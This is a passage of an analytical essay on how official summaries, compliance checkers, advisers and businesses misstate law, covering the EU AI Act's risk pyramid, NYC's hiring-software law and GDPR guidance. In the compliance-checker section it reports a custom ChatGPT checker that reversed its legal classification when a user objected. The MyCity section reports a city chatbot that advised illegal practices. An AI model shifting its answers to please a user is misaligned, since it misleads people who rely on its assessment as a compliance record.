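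The survey does not measure how often guidance misleads people in general, because Cauble chose problems where it was likely to mislead them. She also had no group that answered without guidance, so some respondents may already have held the same mistaken belief. The sample was better educated than the population: about 54 per cent had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 35 per cent of American adults. Cauble does not claim that IRS guidance does more harm than good, and the agency's telephone helpline has scored above 90 per cent in government tests of accuracy. Her results do show that an official, readable summary that is correct for most people can still mislead nearly everyone whose situation it leaves out.

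### The AI Act's risk pyramid

The best-known summary of the AI Act is a pyramid of risk levels. On its overview page, the European Commission writes that the Act "defines 4 levels of risk for AI systems" and shows unacceptable risk at the top, followed by high, limited, and minimal or no risk.

The risk pyramid predates the AI Act. *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act* links it to an earlier model in which Germany's Data Ethics Commission ranked algorithmic systems by how much harm they could do. The European Commission used a similar pyramid for its first proposal, and the image on its website dates from 2021, three years before the Act became law. The labels have also varied. *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act* calls the third level "low risk", whereas the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Pyramid of risks* (2021) used "limited risk" for the third level and "low or minimal risk"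 for the fourth.

The articles of the Act are organised differently:

| Level in the pyramid | What the articles contain |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | A list of "prohibited AI practices" in Article 5 |
| High risk | A category of that name, which Article 6 and two annexes define |
| Limited risk | No category of that name. Article 50 sets transparency duties for "certain AI systems" |
| Minimal or no risk | No category of that name. It covers whatever the other provisions leave out |
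| Not shown | General-purpose AI models, including those with systemic risk, in Articles 51 to 55 |

The articles both name and define only one risk level for AI systems, "high risk". "Unacceptable risk" fairly describes the reason for the bans, and the recitals use similar language. "Limited risk" and "minimal risk" come from the Commission's explanations. Modulos, a vendor of AI compliance software, makes the same point about "limited risk". The European Commission's detailed guidance on Article 50, *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), uses the Act's own phrase in its title.

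In Blank and Osofsky's terms, the two extra labels are a gloss. They can mislead because the levels of a pyramid look like alternatives, and someone who has placed a system on one level will naturally stop looking at the others. The labels would be harmless if they only named each group of duties. *The EU AI Act footnotes 1* (2023), a blog post, compares the Act's categories to tags rather than floors in a building, because several can apply to the same system.

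A chatbot that interviews job applicants and scores their answers is normally a high-risk system because it helps decide whom to hire. Article 50 also requires that applicants be told they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency labelling deployer guide*, under paragraph 6 of that article the transparency duties apply in addition to the high-risk rules. A developer who looks up chatbots in the risk pyramid will find them under limited risk, and may never read the high-risk rules on testing, record-keeping and human oversight.

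Emotion recognition is even harder to place. The Act bans it in workplaces and schools, apart from medical and safety uses. Elsewhere it is generally high-risk, and the people exposed to it must usually be told that it is in use. It can therefore belong on the first, second and third levels, depending on who uses it and why.

The pyramid can also make the law look stricter than it is. It places hiring as a whole on the high-risk level, but Article 6 exempts some systems in sensitive areas if they do not pose a significant risk, such as those that perform only a "narrow procedural task". Software that finds duplicate job applications may qualify. A company using a spam filter still has to support its staff's AI literacy under Article 4, even though the filter itself triggers no duties and the pyramid's bottom level implies that the company has none.

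For AI safety, the most important omission is general-purpose models. The 2021 proposal had no separate chapter on them, and legislators added one during the negotiations. Providers must now document their models and have a policy on copyright. Those whose models pose systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. These duties do not fit on a pyramid of AI systems, because a model is a component that other companies build into their systems. *EU AI Act*, by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, adds general-purpose AI to the "limited-risk" list. It mentions additional obligations, but a reader could still conclude that the developers of the world's most capable models belong in the same category as the makers of customer-service chatbots.

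People disagree about how much this matters. The blog post says the false impression of separate levels is not a major issue, while Modulos, which sells help with the problem, blames the pyramid for "real compliance failures". Nobody seems to have tested readers of the pyramid as Cauble tested readers of tax guidance. Specialists repeat the simplification too. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), an article in a Cambridge journal, says that the Act sorts systems into four tiers. The pyramid is a good first explanation of why a hiring tool faces more rules than a spam filter, but a poor checklist, because it doesn't show that a second category might apply.

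### Compliance checkers

A compliance checker turns this kind of summary into a decision. The user describes an AI system, usually by answering a questionnaire, and the tool reports which parts of the AI Act apply. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) is the first systematic study of these tools. One of the most popular checkers, run by a non-profit organisation, had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

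The researchers searched Google, GitHub, LinkedIn and OpenAI's store for custom chatbots, and found 45 checkers. They kept the 12 that were publicly available, widely used, based on the final text of the Act and could carry out an assessment. Of these, eight were questionnaires, including one from the European Commission. Two were chatbots, and two were technical tools that analyse a model's documentation or test results.

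They then wrote six scenarios: emotion recognition at work, software that screens CVs, an online shop's chatbot, a general-purpose model, a spam filter, and a model used only for research. Running each scenario through the eight questionnaires produced 48 reports. The researchers also checked which of 18 articles each of the 12 tools covered:

| Articles | Subject | Tools covering each article |
|---|---|---|
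| 5 and 6 | Prohibited practices and high-risk classification | 10 |
| 50 and 51 | Transparency, and which models have systemic risk | 9 |
| 53 and 55 | Duties of general-purpose model providers | 7 and 6 |
| 16 and 26 | Duties of high-risk providers and deployers | 6 and 5 |
| 4 | AI literacy | 6 |
| 9 to 15 | Risk management, data, documentation, records, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy and security | 4 or 5 |
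| 27 and 49 | Fundamental rights assessments and registration | 3 |

Most checkers work well for finding out which category a user is in, but much less well for finding out what the user must then do. The gap matters most for Articles 9 to 15, which contain the main safety requirements for high-risk systems. None of the six questionnaires that adapt to the user's answers, including the Commission's, covers any of them. Tao and colleagues offer a sensible explanation, which is that a few questions can establish that a system screens job applicants, but judging whether its training data are adequate requires evidence about the data. Some of the tools are advertised only as a way to classify a system, but users may still assume that classification is all they need to do.

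All eight questionnaires gave a risk level and listed obligations in their reports, but only four identified the user's role, even though a provider and a deployer of the same system have different duties. Only two established whether the user had an AI model or an AI system, a distinction the pyramid also leaves out.

#### Hedged answers

The checkers' reports mostly sound too vague rather than too certain, even though simplexity removes doubt from the law. Tao and colleagues counted sentences containing at least one of 213 words or phrases that signal doubt or a condition, such as "may". On average, these made up 65 per cent of the sentences in a report, ranging from 34 per cent for the most direct questionnaire to 92 per cent for the least direct. The Commission's own checker averaged 83 per cent.

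Some hedging is justified, since a tool may lack a fact on which the law depends. But a useful report would identify the missing fact and explain how it would change the answer. One checker instead gave the provider of a general-purpose model the result that high-risk obligations "may apply directly or indirectly". Hedging also does not seem to increase with the difficulty of the case. It was heaviest for the research-only model and the spam filter, at 73 per cent each, and lightest for the CV software, at 49 per cent, although the spam filter is among the easiest cases under the Act.

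Counting words is a crude test, as the researchers acknowledge. It doesn't distinguish a necessary condition from an evasive "may", and some reports are so short that a few sentences determine the result. Even so, the reports often gave users little to act on. Of 220 sentences containing words such as "must" or "should", only 52 told the user what step to take, and most of the others just stated a duty.

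#### A question that widens a ban

The wording of a checker's questions can also change the law before the checker gives any answer. Article 5's ban on real-time remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, applies only if the identification happens live and at a distance, in a publicly accessible space, and for law enforcement. It also has a few exceptions, such as a police search for a missing person.

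One questionnaire, the TÜV Risk Navigator, reduced the full prohibition to a single option, "real-time biometric identification". Anyone who selected it was immediately told that their system was prohibited.

A supermarket might use live facial recognition, on its own behalf, to spot people it has banned for shoplifting. This is not law enforcement in the Act's sense, so this ban does not apply. The system would probably be high-risk instead and have to meet the requirements of Articles 9 to 15, and the GDPR might forbid it for other reasons. But if the user answers honestly, the checker's only result is that the AI Act bans the system. To reach the right rules, the user has to go back and select "none of the practices mentioned", even though the supermarket does engage in one of them.

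Another questionnaire, from the company trail, avoided the problem by asking about identification "in public places for law enforcement". Those few words restored the main limits of the ban, although the question still left out the exceptions. The same tool can make the law look stricter by simplifying the ban and weaker by leaving out Articles 9 to 15.

#### A chatbot that changed its answer

Chatbots don't rely on fixed questions, but their answers can be inconsistent. Tao and colleagues gave the same prompt to EU AI Act Insight, a custom version of ChatGPT, running on two OpenAI models. It classified the system in question as prohibited with GPT-4o but as high-risk with GPT-5, which the researchers considered correct. In another conversation, it first classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected.

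OpenAI has since replaced both models with more capable ones, so these particular errors may no longer occur. The difference between the models still matters to anyone who keeps a chatbot's answer as a record of compliance, because the answer changed with the model while the law and the facts stayed the same. The user who objected got a better answer, but a company hoping to avoid the high-risk rules could object in the same way to get a more lenient one.

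#### How far to trust the study

Tao and colleagues say they did not establish definitive legal answers to judge the checkers against, because whether a provision applies depends on detailed facts and exceptions. When they call an answer wrong, they mean it is wrong under the assumptions of their scenario. Two of them assessed the tools separately and settled disagreements by discussion, but they did not publish a measure of how often they had disagreed.

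The scenarios also show how hard it is to avoid relying on informal texts, since a study of how well tools reflect the law relied partly on the Commission's summary of it. The researchers cite the Act itself as the basis for the expected category of the CV software and the research model, but for the other four scenarios they cite the Commission's overview, its guidelines or the code of practice. The spam filter, for example, counts as minimal risk because official materials describe it that way. All four of these classifications seem reasonable.

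The researchers also studied the tools, not the people who use them. Their warning of a "false sense of compliance" is plausible given what Cauble found about confidence, but they did not observe any company skipping a safeguard because of a checker's report. They recommend using the checkers only for a first orientation, which seems right.

Users also need to check when a checker was last updated. The researchers inspected the tools in September 2025, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026. A checker that nobody has updated since then will give the old starting date for the high-risk duties and leave out the bans that the Omnibus added.

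### When the official chatbot is wrong

A government's own chatbot can make worse mistakes than a private checker, and people have more reason to believe it. In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot on MyCity, its website for residents and businesses, to answer questions about running a business, using a language model supplied by Microsoft. In March 2024 reporters at The Markup, a technology news site, found that its answers included claims that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, landlords could refuse tenants who paid with housing vouchers, and shops could stop accepting cash. All three are illegal in New York.

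These errors go beyond simplexity. An IRS publication that leaves out an exception usually starts from a real rule, but the chatbot stated the opposite of the rule. The IRS's online tool uses fixed questions, so an expert can trace a bad answer to its source and correct it for everyone. A chatbot that writes each answer from scratch can answer correctly for one user and still get it wrong for another.

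Mayor Eric Adams defended the chatbot as a pilot project and kept it online, and the city strengthened its warnings that answers could be wrong. But a shop owner who had to check every answer against the city's laws would have had little use for the chatbot. Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, said in January 2026 that he would shut it down to save money.

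## How lawyers, consultants and the press pass a rule on

Most people learn about a new legal duty from people paid to explain it, such as lawyers, consultants, trade journalists and personnel staff. Like officials who write summaries, they leave things out to make a rule readable. They may also gain or lose depending on how serious the rule sounds.

### The inflated threat of wrongful discharge

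Edelman, Abraham and Erlanger (1992), in *Professional Construction of Law*, compared what American professional journals wrote about a new kind of lawsuit over dismissals with the risk it actually posed. Under the doctrine of employment at will, employers in most American states can dismiss a worker at any time without giving a reason. Courts have made exceptions, most of which developed in the 1980s (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2001). Under one exception, the implied contract, a court may require good cause for dismissal if a staff handbook or a manager's assurances led the worker to expect it.

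Edelman and her colleagues surveyed published cases in six states to estimate the real risk from implied-contract claims, then analysed articles in personnel and law journals to see how large the threat looked to readers. They found a "striking disparity", with both professions presenting the doctrine as far more dangerous than the cases suggested. Titles from the period, cited in the law review note *Disclaimers of Wrongful Discharge Liability* (1992), illustrate the tone: "How to Fire Without Getting Burned", "Employee Terminations: Risky Business" and "An Employment-at-Will Vulnerability Audit".

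Advisers have reasons to make a legal threat look large, and they can do so without lying. A worried employer pays a lawyer to review its handbook and approve its dismissals. A personnel manager who knows how to prevent lawsuits gains influence inside the company. If an adviser overstates a risk and no lawsuit comes, the advice seems to have worked, but an adviser who understates it may lose the client.

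Published cases are an imperfect measure of risk, however. Most disputes end before a court publishes anything, and an employer that wins still has to pay its lawyers. In the decision model above, the cases help estimate q, the chance of losing, and f, the cost of losing, but they provide very little information about i, the cost of the dispute itself. Some of the fear may therefore have been reasonable.

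A later economic study, *The Cost of Wrongful Discharge Laws*, estimates that the implied-contract exception reduced state employment rates by 0.8 to 1.7 per cent, while two other exceptions had no robust effect. The estimate doesn't show whether employers hired fewer people because lawsuits were expensive or because they believed their advisers' exaggerated warnings. If it was the warnings, they harmed workers who had never sued anyone.

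### Legal endogeneity

Edelman developed such findings into the theory of legal endogeneity, which she set out most fully in her book *Working Law* (2016). On the usual view, legislatures and courts make law and companies respond to it. Edelman argued that the companies' responses also shape the law. Her account runs roughly as follows:

1. A legislature passes a vague law. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination at work but says little about what an employer must do to prevent it.
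2. Lawyers and personnel professionals tell companies what the law means for them, often in terms of the risk of a lawsuit.
3. Companies adopt the visible measures these advisers recommend, such as a written policy, a grievance procedure or a training course. They copy one another until the measures look like normal compliance.
4. Managers and employees start to think of the measures as the law. An employee whose complaint has failed in a fair-looking internal procedure may decide that she has no case.
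5. Judges who must decide whether an employer behaved properly look at what other employers do. They treat the existence of a policy as evidence of fair treatment, sometimes without asking whether the policy works.

American law on sexual harassment illustrates the last step. In two 1998 cases, *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, the Supreme Court gave employers a defence when a supervisor harasses an employee but the company has not dismissed, demoted or similarly penalised her. The employer must show that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedures it offered. Personnel professionals had already been recommending grievance procedures as protection against lawsuits for years, with little support from the courts.

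Edelman and several colleagues also read about a thousand federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' procedures without examining whether these were adequate.

The law professor Ari Waldman applied the theory to privacy in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). The GDPR requires "appropriate technical and organisational measures" and data protection "by design", but does not tell an engineer how to build an app. Lawyers, compliance staff and software vendors fill the gap with policies, impact assessments, training and records. Waldman argued that many of them treat privacy law mainly as a risk to the company, and complete paperwork instead of asking whether a product protects its users. Regulators can reinforce this when they accept the paperwork as proof of compliance.

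One of several objections to the thesis is that the law sometimes requires paperwork. The GDPR requires impact assessments for risky processing, so a company that carries one out is obeying the regulation.

Vague law can also lead to better protection. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed leading corporate privacy officers for *Privacy on the Ground* (2015) and argued that open-ended rules in the United States and Germany had given these officers room to build strong programmes. Waldman interviewed engineers and designers and found that little of this had reached their work. Both findings could be right, since privacy officers may think highly of programmes that have little influence on the product.

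Judges who defer more often may be right to do so, because some grievance procedures work and can reasonably count in an employer's favour.

The early steps of the theory seem well supported, and the 1992 study is direct evidence for the second step. Most of the evidence for judicial deference comes from American employment law, so it is harder to establish elsewhere. The AI Act has produced too little case law to test it.

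### Businesses that repeat official guidance

People also learn about the law from businesses that are not legal advisers. *Channels of Tax Law (Mis)Information* (Cauble, 2026) collects American examples from leading companies' websites and court cases. Mortgage lenders explain the tax treatment of home loans, car makers describe credits for electric vehicles, and drugstores list what customers can buy with tax-free health accounts. Debt collectors write to debtors about the tax consequences of not paying, and a pediatricians' office in Boston tells parents about the child tax credit.

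Many of these businesses pass on informal IRS guidance and so magnify its effect, whether good or bad. If an IRS publication leaves out an exception, a company that copies it misleads customers who have never opened an IRS publication and may be thinking about buying a house or a car, not about their tax returns. Copying can also make a mistake look more reliable, because someone who finds the same statement on three company websites may not realise that all three took it from one source.

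Businesses also add errors. In December 2025 a guide for first-time buyers from Redfin, a property company, still gave $1 million as the limit on mortgages that qualify for tax relief on interest. In 2017 Congress had lowered the limit to $750,000 for most new loans. The guide also introduced the relief as a tax "credit", although it is a deduction. A credit of $10,000 cuts a tax bill by $10,000, but a deduction of $10,000 saves someone taxed at 22 per cent only $2,200. Many owners get nothing from it. In 2018, 18 per cent of American homeowners claimed the deduction, while about 37 per cent had a mortgage.

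These mistakes all make buying a house look cheaper than it is, which benefits a property company just as a large legal threat benefits a lawyer. But nothing suggests Redfin misled anyone on purpose, and the simpler explanation is that nobody updated the page.

Cauble's examples don't show how often companies get tax law wrong, and some of the information is accurate and useful. In some places the law requires employers to tell their staff about a tax credit for low-paid workers. Cauble is more concerned that the information in many of the examples is less accurate for people with lower incomes. The companies' pages often recommend consulting a tax professional, but some readers will act without one.

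### Vienna's nameplates

In October 2018 Wiener Wohnen, which manages Vienna's public housing, announced that it would replace tenants' names with flat numbers on the doorbells of about 220,000 flats. A tenant had complained that the nameplate violated his privacy, and the city's data protection officials had agreed that displaying a name with a flat number breached the GDPR, which had applied for less than five months. The news soon reached Germany, where a national landlords' association advised its members to remove nameplates too.

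The European Commission then said that the GDPR did not require anyone to take names off doorbells or letterboxes. Germany's federal data protection commissioner also considered the removals unnecessary. The GDPR covers automated processing of personal data, and manual processing only if the data belong to a filing system, so it usually does not apply to an ordinary nameplate.

Vienna's reading had some basis, because a landlord that prints nameplates from a tenant database has a weaker argument that no automated processing is involved. But even where the GDPR applies, consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data. Another is legitimate interest, such as helping visitors, postal workers and ambulance crews find the right door, as long as the tenant's interests do not outweigh it. Wiener Wohnen could have taken down the nameplate of the tenant who complained and left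 the others up.

The authority over-complied, giving up something useful to satisfy a duty that probably did not exist. It had an incentive to do so, because replacing labels was cheap and the new fines had received enormous publicity. The correction came from the Commission and a regulator rather than a court, so it had no more legal force than the advice that caused the problem.

### New York City's law on hiring software

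The opposite problem seems to have arisen in New York. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* prohibits employers from screening candidates with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

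The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In an example from the department's rule, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants, or 52 per cent, and 170 of 390 Black applicants, or 44 per cent. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. Under a rule of thumb in federal employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool without breaking this law.

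#### What counts as a tool

An employer has none of these duties if its software is not an automated employment decision tool. The department explained the term in a binding rule in April 2023. It then published an FAQ, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), only two business days before enforcement began, as Ray, Sislak and Freedberg (2023), in *NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Issues Guidance on AI Regulations*, pointed out. The three texts treat the key phrase differently:

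| Text | When the software is covered |
|---|---|
| Local Law 144 (binding) | Its score, classification or recommendation serves "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" |
| The department's rule (binding) | The employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions |
| The FAQ (informal) | It "substantially assists or replaces discretionary decision-making", with no further test |

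Suppose two employers buy the same software. The first bases 40 per cent of its decision on the software's score, 30 per cent on experience and 30 per cent on a writing test. It needs an audit because the score has the most weight. The second weights the three criteria equally, so it needs an audit only if it lets the score overrule the other two. The first employer could therefore avoid the law by making its weights equal.

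A binding rule adopted after public consultation narrowed the wording of the New York City law, so an employer that relies on the narrower definitions is following the law. The law firm Proskauer had told clients in an October 2022 alert, *New Proposed Rules on New York City Law*, that the proposed definitions would "narrow" that wording.

The FAQ makes the law look broader than it is because it omits the three-part test. It links to the binding rule but calls it "additional guidance". Cole Schotz's *New York City Issues New Guidance Regarding Artificial Intelligence Law*, another law firm alert, begins its definition of a covered tool with the FAQ's wording, much as the companies Cauble discusses repeat the IRS. The FAQ is helpful on other points. For example, it explains that the law, which applies "in the city", covers a fully remote job associated with a New York office.

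#### Eighteen audits

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (2024), the resulting paper, reports that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice, including only 11 that had posted both.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have used it in a way the rule doesn't cover. An employer may also send its notices by email, where the students could not see them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can confirm that an employer complied but cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up enquiry, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the others used such tools elsewhere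 but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. The sample consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or restaurants.

Press coverage dropped these qualifications. Legal Reader wrote that a "mere 18 out of 391 NYC employers" had posted audits and that the law had "largely gone ignored". But 124 of the 391 had no job openings in New York at the time.

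Even specialists changed a number as they repeated it. An earlier search had found 19 audits, 14 from employers and five from software vendors, which the law does not cover. *Auditing Work*, a research paper by Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues (2024), gives this breakdown but later refers to 19 employers instead of 14. Groves's report for policymakers, *Code & conduct* (2024), puts the total at around 20 employers, which may be fair because later searches found a few more.

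#### What auditors said about their clients

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. Auditors had to negotiate with companies' lawyers over whether a system was covered, and one said the "first hurdle" was clients' doubts about whether an audit was worth the money. Several interviewees blamed the law's narrow definition of covered systems on lobbying by large employers and software vendors. The auditors know the field well, but a wider law would bring them more customers.

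According to *Null Compliance*, several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a system that the law covered and then declined to publish the audit. The researchers suggest, though no lawyer confirmed it, that lawyers may have advised this because a published audit could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. The published audits are consistent with that inference. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, whereas auditors said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would not meet that threshold.

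The decision model helps explain why an employer might prefer not to publish an audit. The cost of complying, c, includes both the auditor's fee and the risk of a discrimination lawsuit. The researchers put the maximum fine under Local Law 144 at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and argue that a discrimination case could cost much more. But the one settlement they cite, over software that rejected older applicants, was for only $365,000, so publishing might well be cheaper if fines were certain. However, the city relied on complaints, and applicants rarely know what software has assessed them, so p, the chance of an inquiry, was very low.

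Some employers and vendors did more than the law required. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer that its software was not covered, and vendors commissioned audits although the law places no duty on vendors. Two interviewees said helping companies become "audit ready" and adopt broader AI policies paid better than helping them complete an audit. Advisers could therefore make money from the law whether or not it applied to their clients.

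Auditors did not always follow informal guidance. The FAQ forbids them to guess applicants' race or sex, for instance from their names, but interviewees said that some still did. One client without any data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women. Groves and colleagues attribute the ban to the city's regulations, but the explicit wording is in the FAQ. The rule only requires data collected during the tool's use or, if there is too little, test data.

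#### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and flagged one problem. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the same companies. This is stronger evidence of under-compliance than the student search, although the same caution about "potential" applies. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

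Advisers quickly turned the criticism of the city into a warning for employers. Thrift (2026), in *The NYC Local Law 144 Bias Audit Just Got Real*, says anyone is "out of compliance" if they used AI to filter "a single New York City job applicant" in the past year and cannot produce an audit, a published summary and a notice. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* (2026), a vendor's page, describes the law as covering any tool that screens, ranks or scores candidates. Neither description is accurate for the second employer in the example above, which gives the software's score no more weight than any other factor. As in the 1992 study, the advice seems to overstate the legal threat, though many employers may be doing too little.

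The vendor also tells applicants on its page that they can ask for an alternative without AI. They can, but the rule says the employer does not have to provide one.

### The AI Act on Hugging Face

Developers also describe the law to one another. Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, datasets and small applications, lets owners describe each of these on a page called a "card". Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched more than 4.2 million cards for references to the AI Act in *Studying AI Act Mentions*. They collected the data in September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. Two of the researchers classified every match by hand and agreed on about 95 per cent before discussing the rest.

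Only 1,394 cards, or about one in 3,000, mentioned the Act in a relevant way. Of these, 1,128 contained what the researchers call a compliance or responsibility statement, usually a sentence or a paragraph. Such statements were even more common for models, with 955 on 1,012 cards. Some owners declared that their model complied, some passed responsibility to whoever used it, and others classified it under the Act, for instance as a system that "may qualify" as high-risk. Most statements concerned who was responsible, and few explained how anyone had complied.

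An owner whose model card doesn't mention the Act may still comply with it. Providers of many small models have no duties under the Act's rules for general-purpose models, and providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from some of the documentation duties. An owner can also publish a required summary of training data without naming the Act. The researchers did not check whether the same owners had pasted identical text onto many cards, so the 1,128 statements may represent far fewer separate decisions.

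Nine cards claimed that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. One owner argued that a model was not a general-purpose model because its training had used fewer than 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which the owner treated as the Act's threshold. That number comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines, where it is only indicative, and the Act's definition contains no such threshold. Even a correct claim would remove only the duties for general-purpose models. Someone who used the model to screen job applicants could still have to meet the high-risk rules.

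Other developers consult a model card before building on the model. A company that reads "compliant with the EU AI Act" on a card learns that the owner is confident the model complies, but it cannot tell which duties the owner considered or what tests, if any, the owner ran.

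## GDPR guidance and what courts later made of it

The dispute over Vienna's nameplates ended without a judgment, but courts have ruled on several other informal readings of the GDPR. Some of these readings went from a regulator's website to the Court of Justice and back.

### The French ban on cookie walls

A cookie wall blocks a website or app for anyone who refuses tracking cookies. French law requires consent for most such cookies, and under the GDPR's definition in Article 4(11), consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". None of the GDPR's articles mentions cookie walls, which leaves open whether a user who must accept cookies or leave has consented freely.

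The French data protection authority, the CNIL, wrote in guidelines of 4 July 2019 that consent is valid only if a person who refuses suffers no major inconvenience, such as being shut out of a website. It also cited the European Data Protection Board's statement that cookie walls did not comply with the GDPR.

Companies did not have to change their websites at once, because the CNIL had promised in a press release not to penalise operators during a transition period. In his advisory opinion on the guidelines in *Association des agences conseil en communication et autres*, Lallet (2020) reminded the judges that the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, had refused to annul that promise. Nine trade associations, whose members included advertisers, publishers and online shops, asked the same court to annul the guidelines themselves.

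In *Association des agences-conseils en communication et autres* (19 June 2020), the Conseil d'État ruled for the applicants on one paragraph of the CNIL's soft-law text. It held that the CNIL was free to report the Board's opinion, because it had not presented that opinion as binding. But the CNIL could not use soft law to derive a general and absolute ban from the requirement of free consent alone.

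The judges applied the same distinction to the rest of the guidelines. The CNIL had written that certain cookies for measuring a site's audience, which need no consent, should last no longer than 13 months, and that sites should delete the resulting data after 25 months. The court held that the CNIL could recommend these periods but had no power to set a legal limit. It also upheld the CNIL's view that refusing cookies must be as easy as accepting them. At the end of 2021, the CNIL fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because their users needed more clicks to refuse cookies than to accept them.

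The court did not decide whether cookie walls are legal. It said so in its own press release, Conseil d'État's *Le Conseil d'État annule partiellement les lignes directrices de la CNIL* (2020), where it also acknowledged that soft law strongly influences what companies do. Law firms passed the ruling on with varying care:

- Orrick's *French Court Annuls Parts of the CNIL's Cookie Guidelines* (2020) tells clients that the court left the substance open.
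- In Inside Privacy's *French Council of State Decides that the French Supervisory Authority Cannot Prohibit*, the ruling becomes a finding that a blanket ban "cannot be deduced from the text of the GDPR". This sounds much more like a decision on the substance.
- K&L Gates' *French Administrative Supreme Court Endorses Data Protection Authority's Position on Cookies* (2020) contrasts the CNIL's ban with the Board's guidelines of May 2020, which the firm read as calling for a case-by-case assessment. The Board had in fact written there that access to a service must not depend on consent to cookies, which is about as strict as the CNIL's version.

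The CNIL announced on the day of the judgment that it would comply, according to Hunton's *French Highest Administrative Court Partially Annuls CNIL Cookie Guidelines*. In its revised guidelines of September 2020, the CNIL said that a cookie wall may undermine free consent in certain cases. So the CNIL may still have been right about many cookie walls, but it was wrong to present a contestable view as a settled prohibition.

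### Commercial interests in the Netherlands

Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR, the last of the six legal grounds for using personal data, covers processing "necessary for the purposes of the legitimate interests" of the organisation or a third party, unless the interests or fundamental rights of the people concerned override them. Companies like this ground because they don't have to ask anyone's permission.

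On 1 November 2019 the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its interpretation of point (f). The regulator accepted an interest as legitimate only if the law recognised it as worthy of protection, which excluded purely commercial interests. Veerkamp (2019), in *DDMA geeft uitleg bij Normuitleg voor de grondslag 'gerechtvaardigd belang'*, writes that many organisations had been waiting for the document because they still did not know how to apply this ground. Within three weeks the direct marketers' association had published its own annotated version.

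The regulator also based fines on this reading. On 20 December 2019 it fined the Dutch tennis association, the KNLTB, €525,000 for selling its members' details to two sponsors in June 2018 without asking the members. One sponsor, a sports shop, posted them a leaflet of special offers, and the other, the country's largest gambling provider, wanted to telephone them. The sale took place more than a year before the guidance appeared, so the association could not have consulted it.

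The regulator fined VoetbalTV, a video platform that filmed amateur football matches, €575,000. A district court annulled the fine in November 2020, holding that the regulator had misinterpreted "legitimate interest". By then the company was bankrupt, Computable reported, though the fine was not necessarily the cause. The regulator appealed and lost in July 2022. The highest administrative court ruled on a narrower ground, that the regulator had ignored VoetbalTV's non-commercial interests, and so left open whether a purely commercial interest could ever be enough.

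The European Commission had meanwhile told the regulator that it disagreed. In written questions, members of the Dutch parliament cited the Commission's view from March 2020 that the regulator's position was far too strict (Tweede Kamer, 2022). But the Commission cannot instruct an independent data protection authority, and its letter did not outrank the regulator's guidance.

#### What the Court of Justice decided

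The tennis association's case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled on 4 October 2024. In CJEU's *Koninklijke Nederlandse Lawn Tennisbond* (2024), the judges repeated that point (f) sets three conditions, all of which an organisation must meet:

1. It must pursue a legitimate interest. The interest has to be lawful, but no statute needs to provide for it, so a commercial interest can qualify. The judges found support in recital 47, which gives direct marketing as an example.
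2. The processing must be strictly necessary for that interest. The judges pointed out that the association could have told its members about the plan and asked whether they agreed.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the organisation's interest. Here the Amsterdam court had to consider whether someone joining a tennis club would expect the association to sell their details. It also had to weigh the risk of exposing members to gambling addiction.

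The regulator lost only on the first condition. The judges' remarks on the other two suggest that the sale may well have been illegal anyway. The Amsterdam court never decided, because the two sides settled in October 2025. The settlement cut the fine to €250,000, with a further reduction possible, according to MLex's *Dutch tennis association KNLTB sees GDPR fine cut by more than half* (2025).

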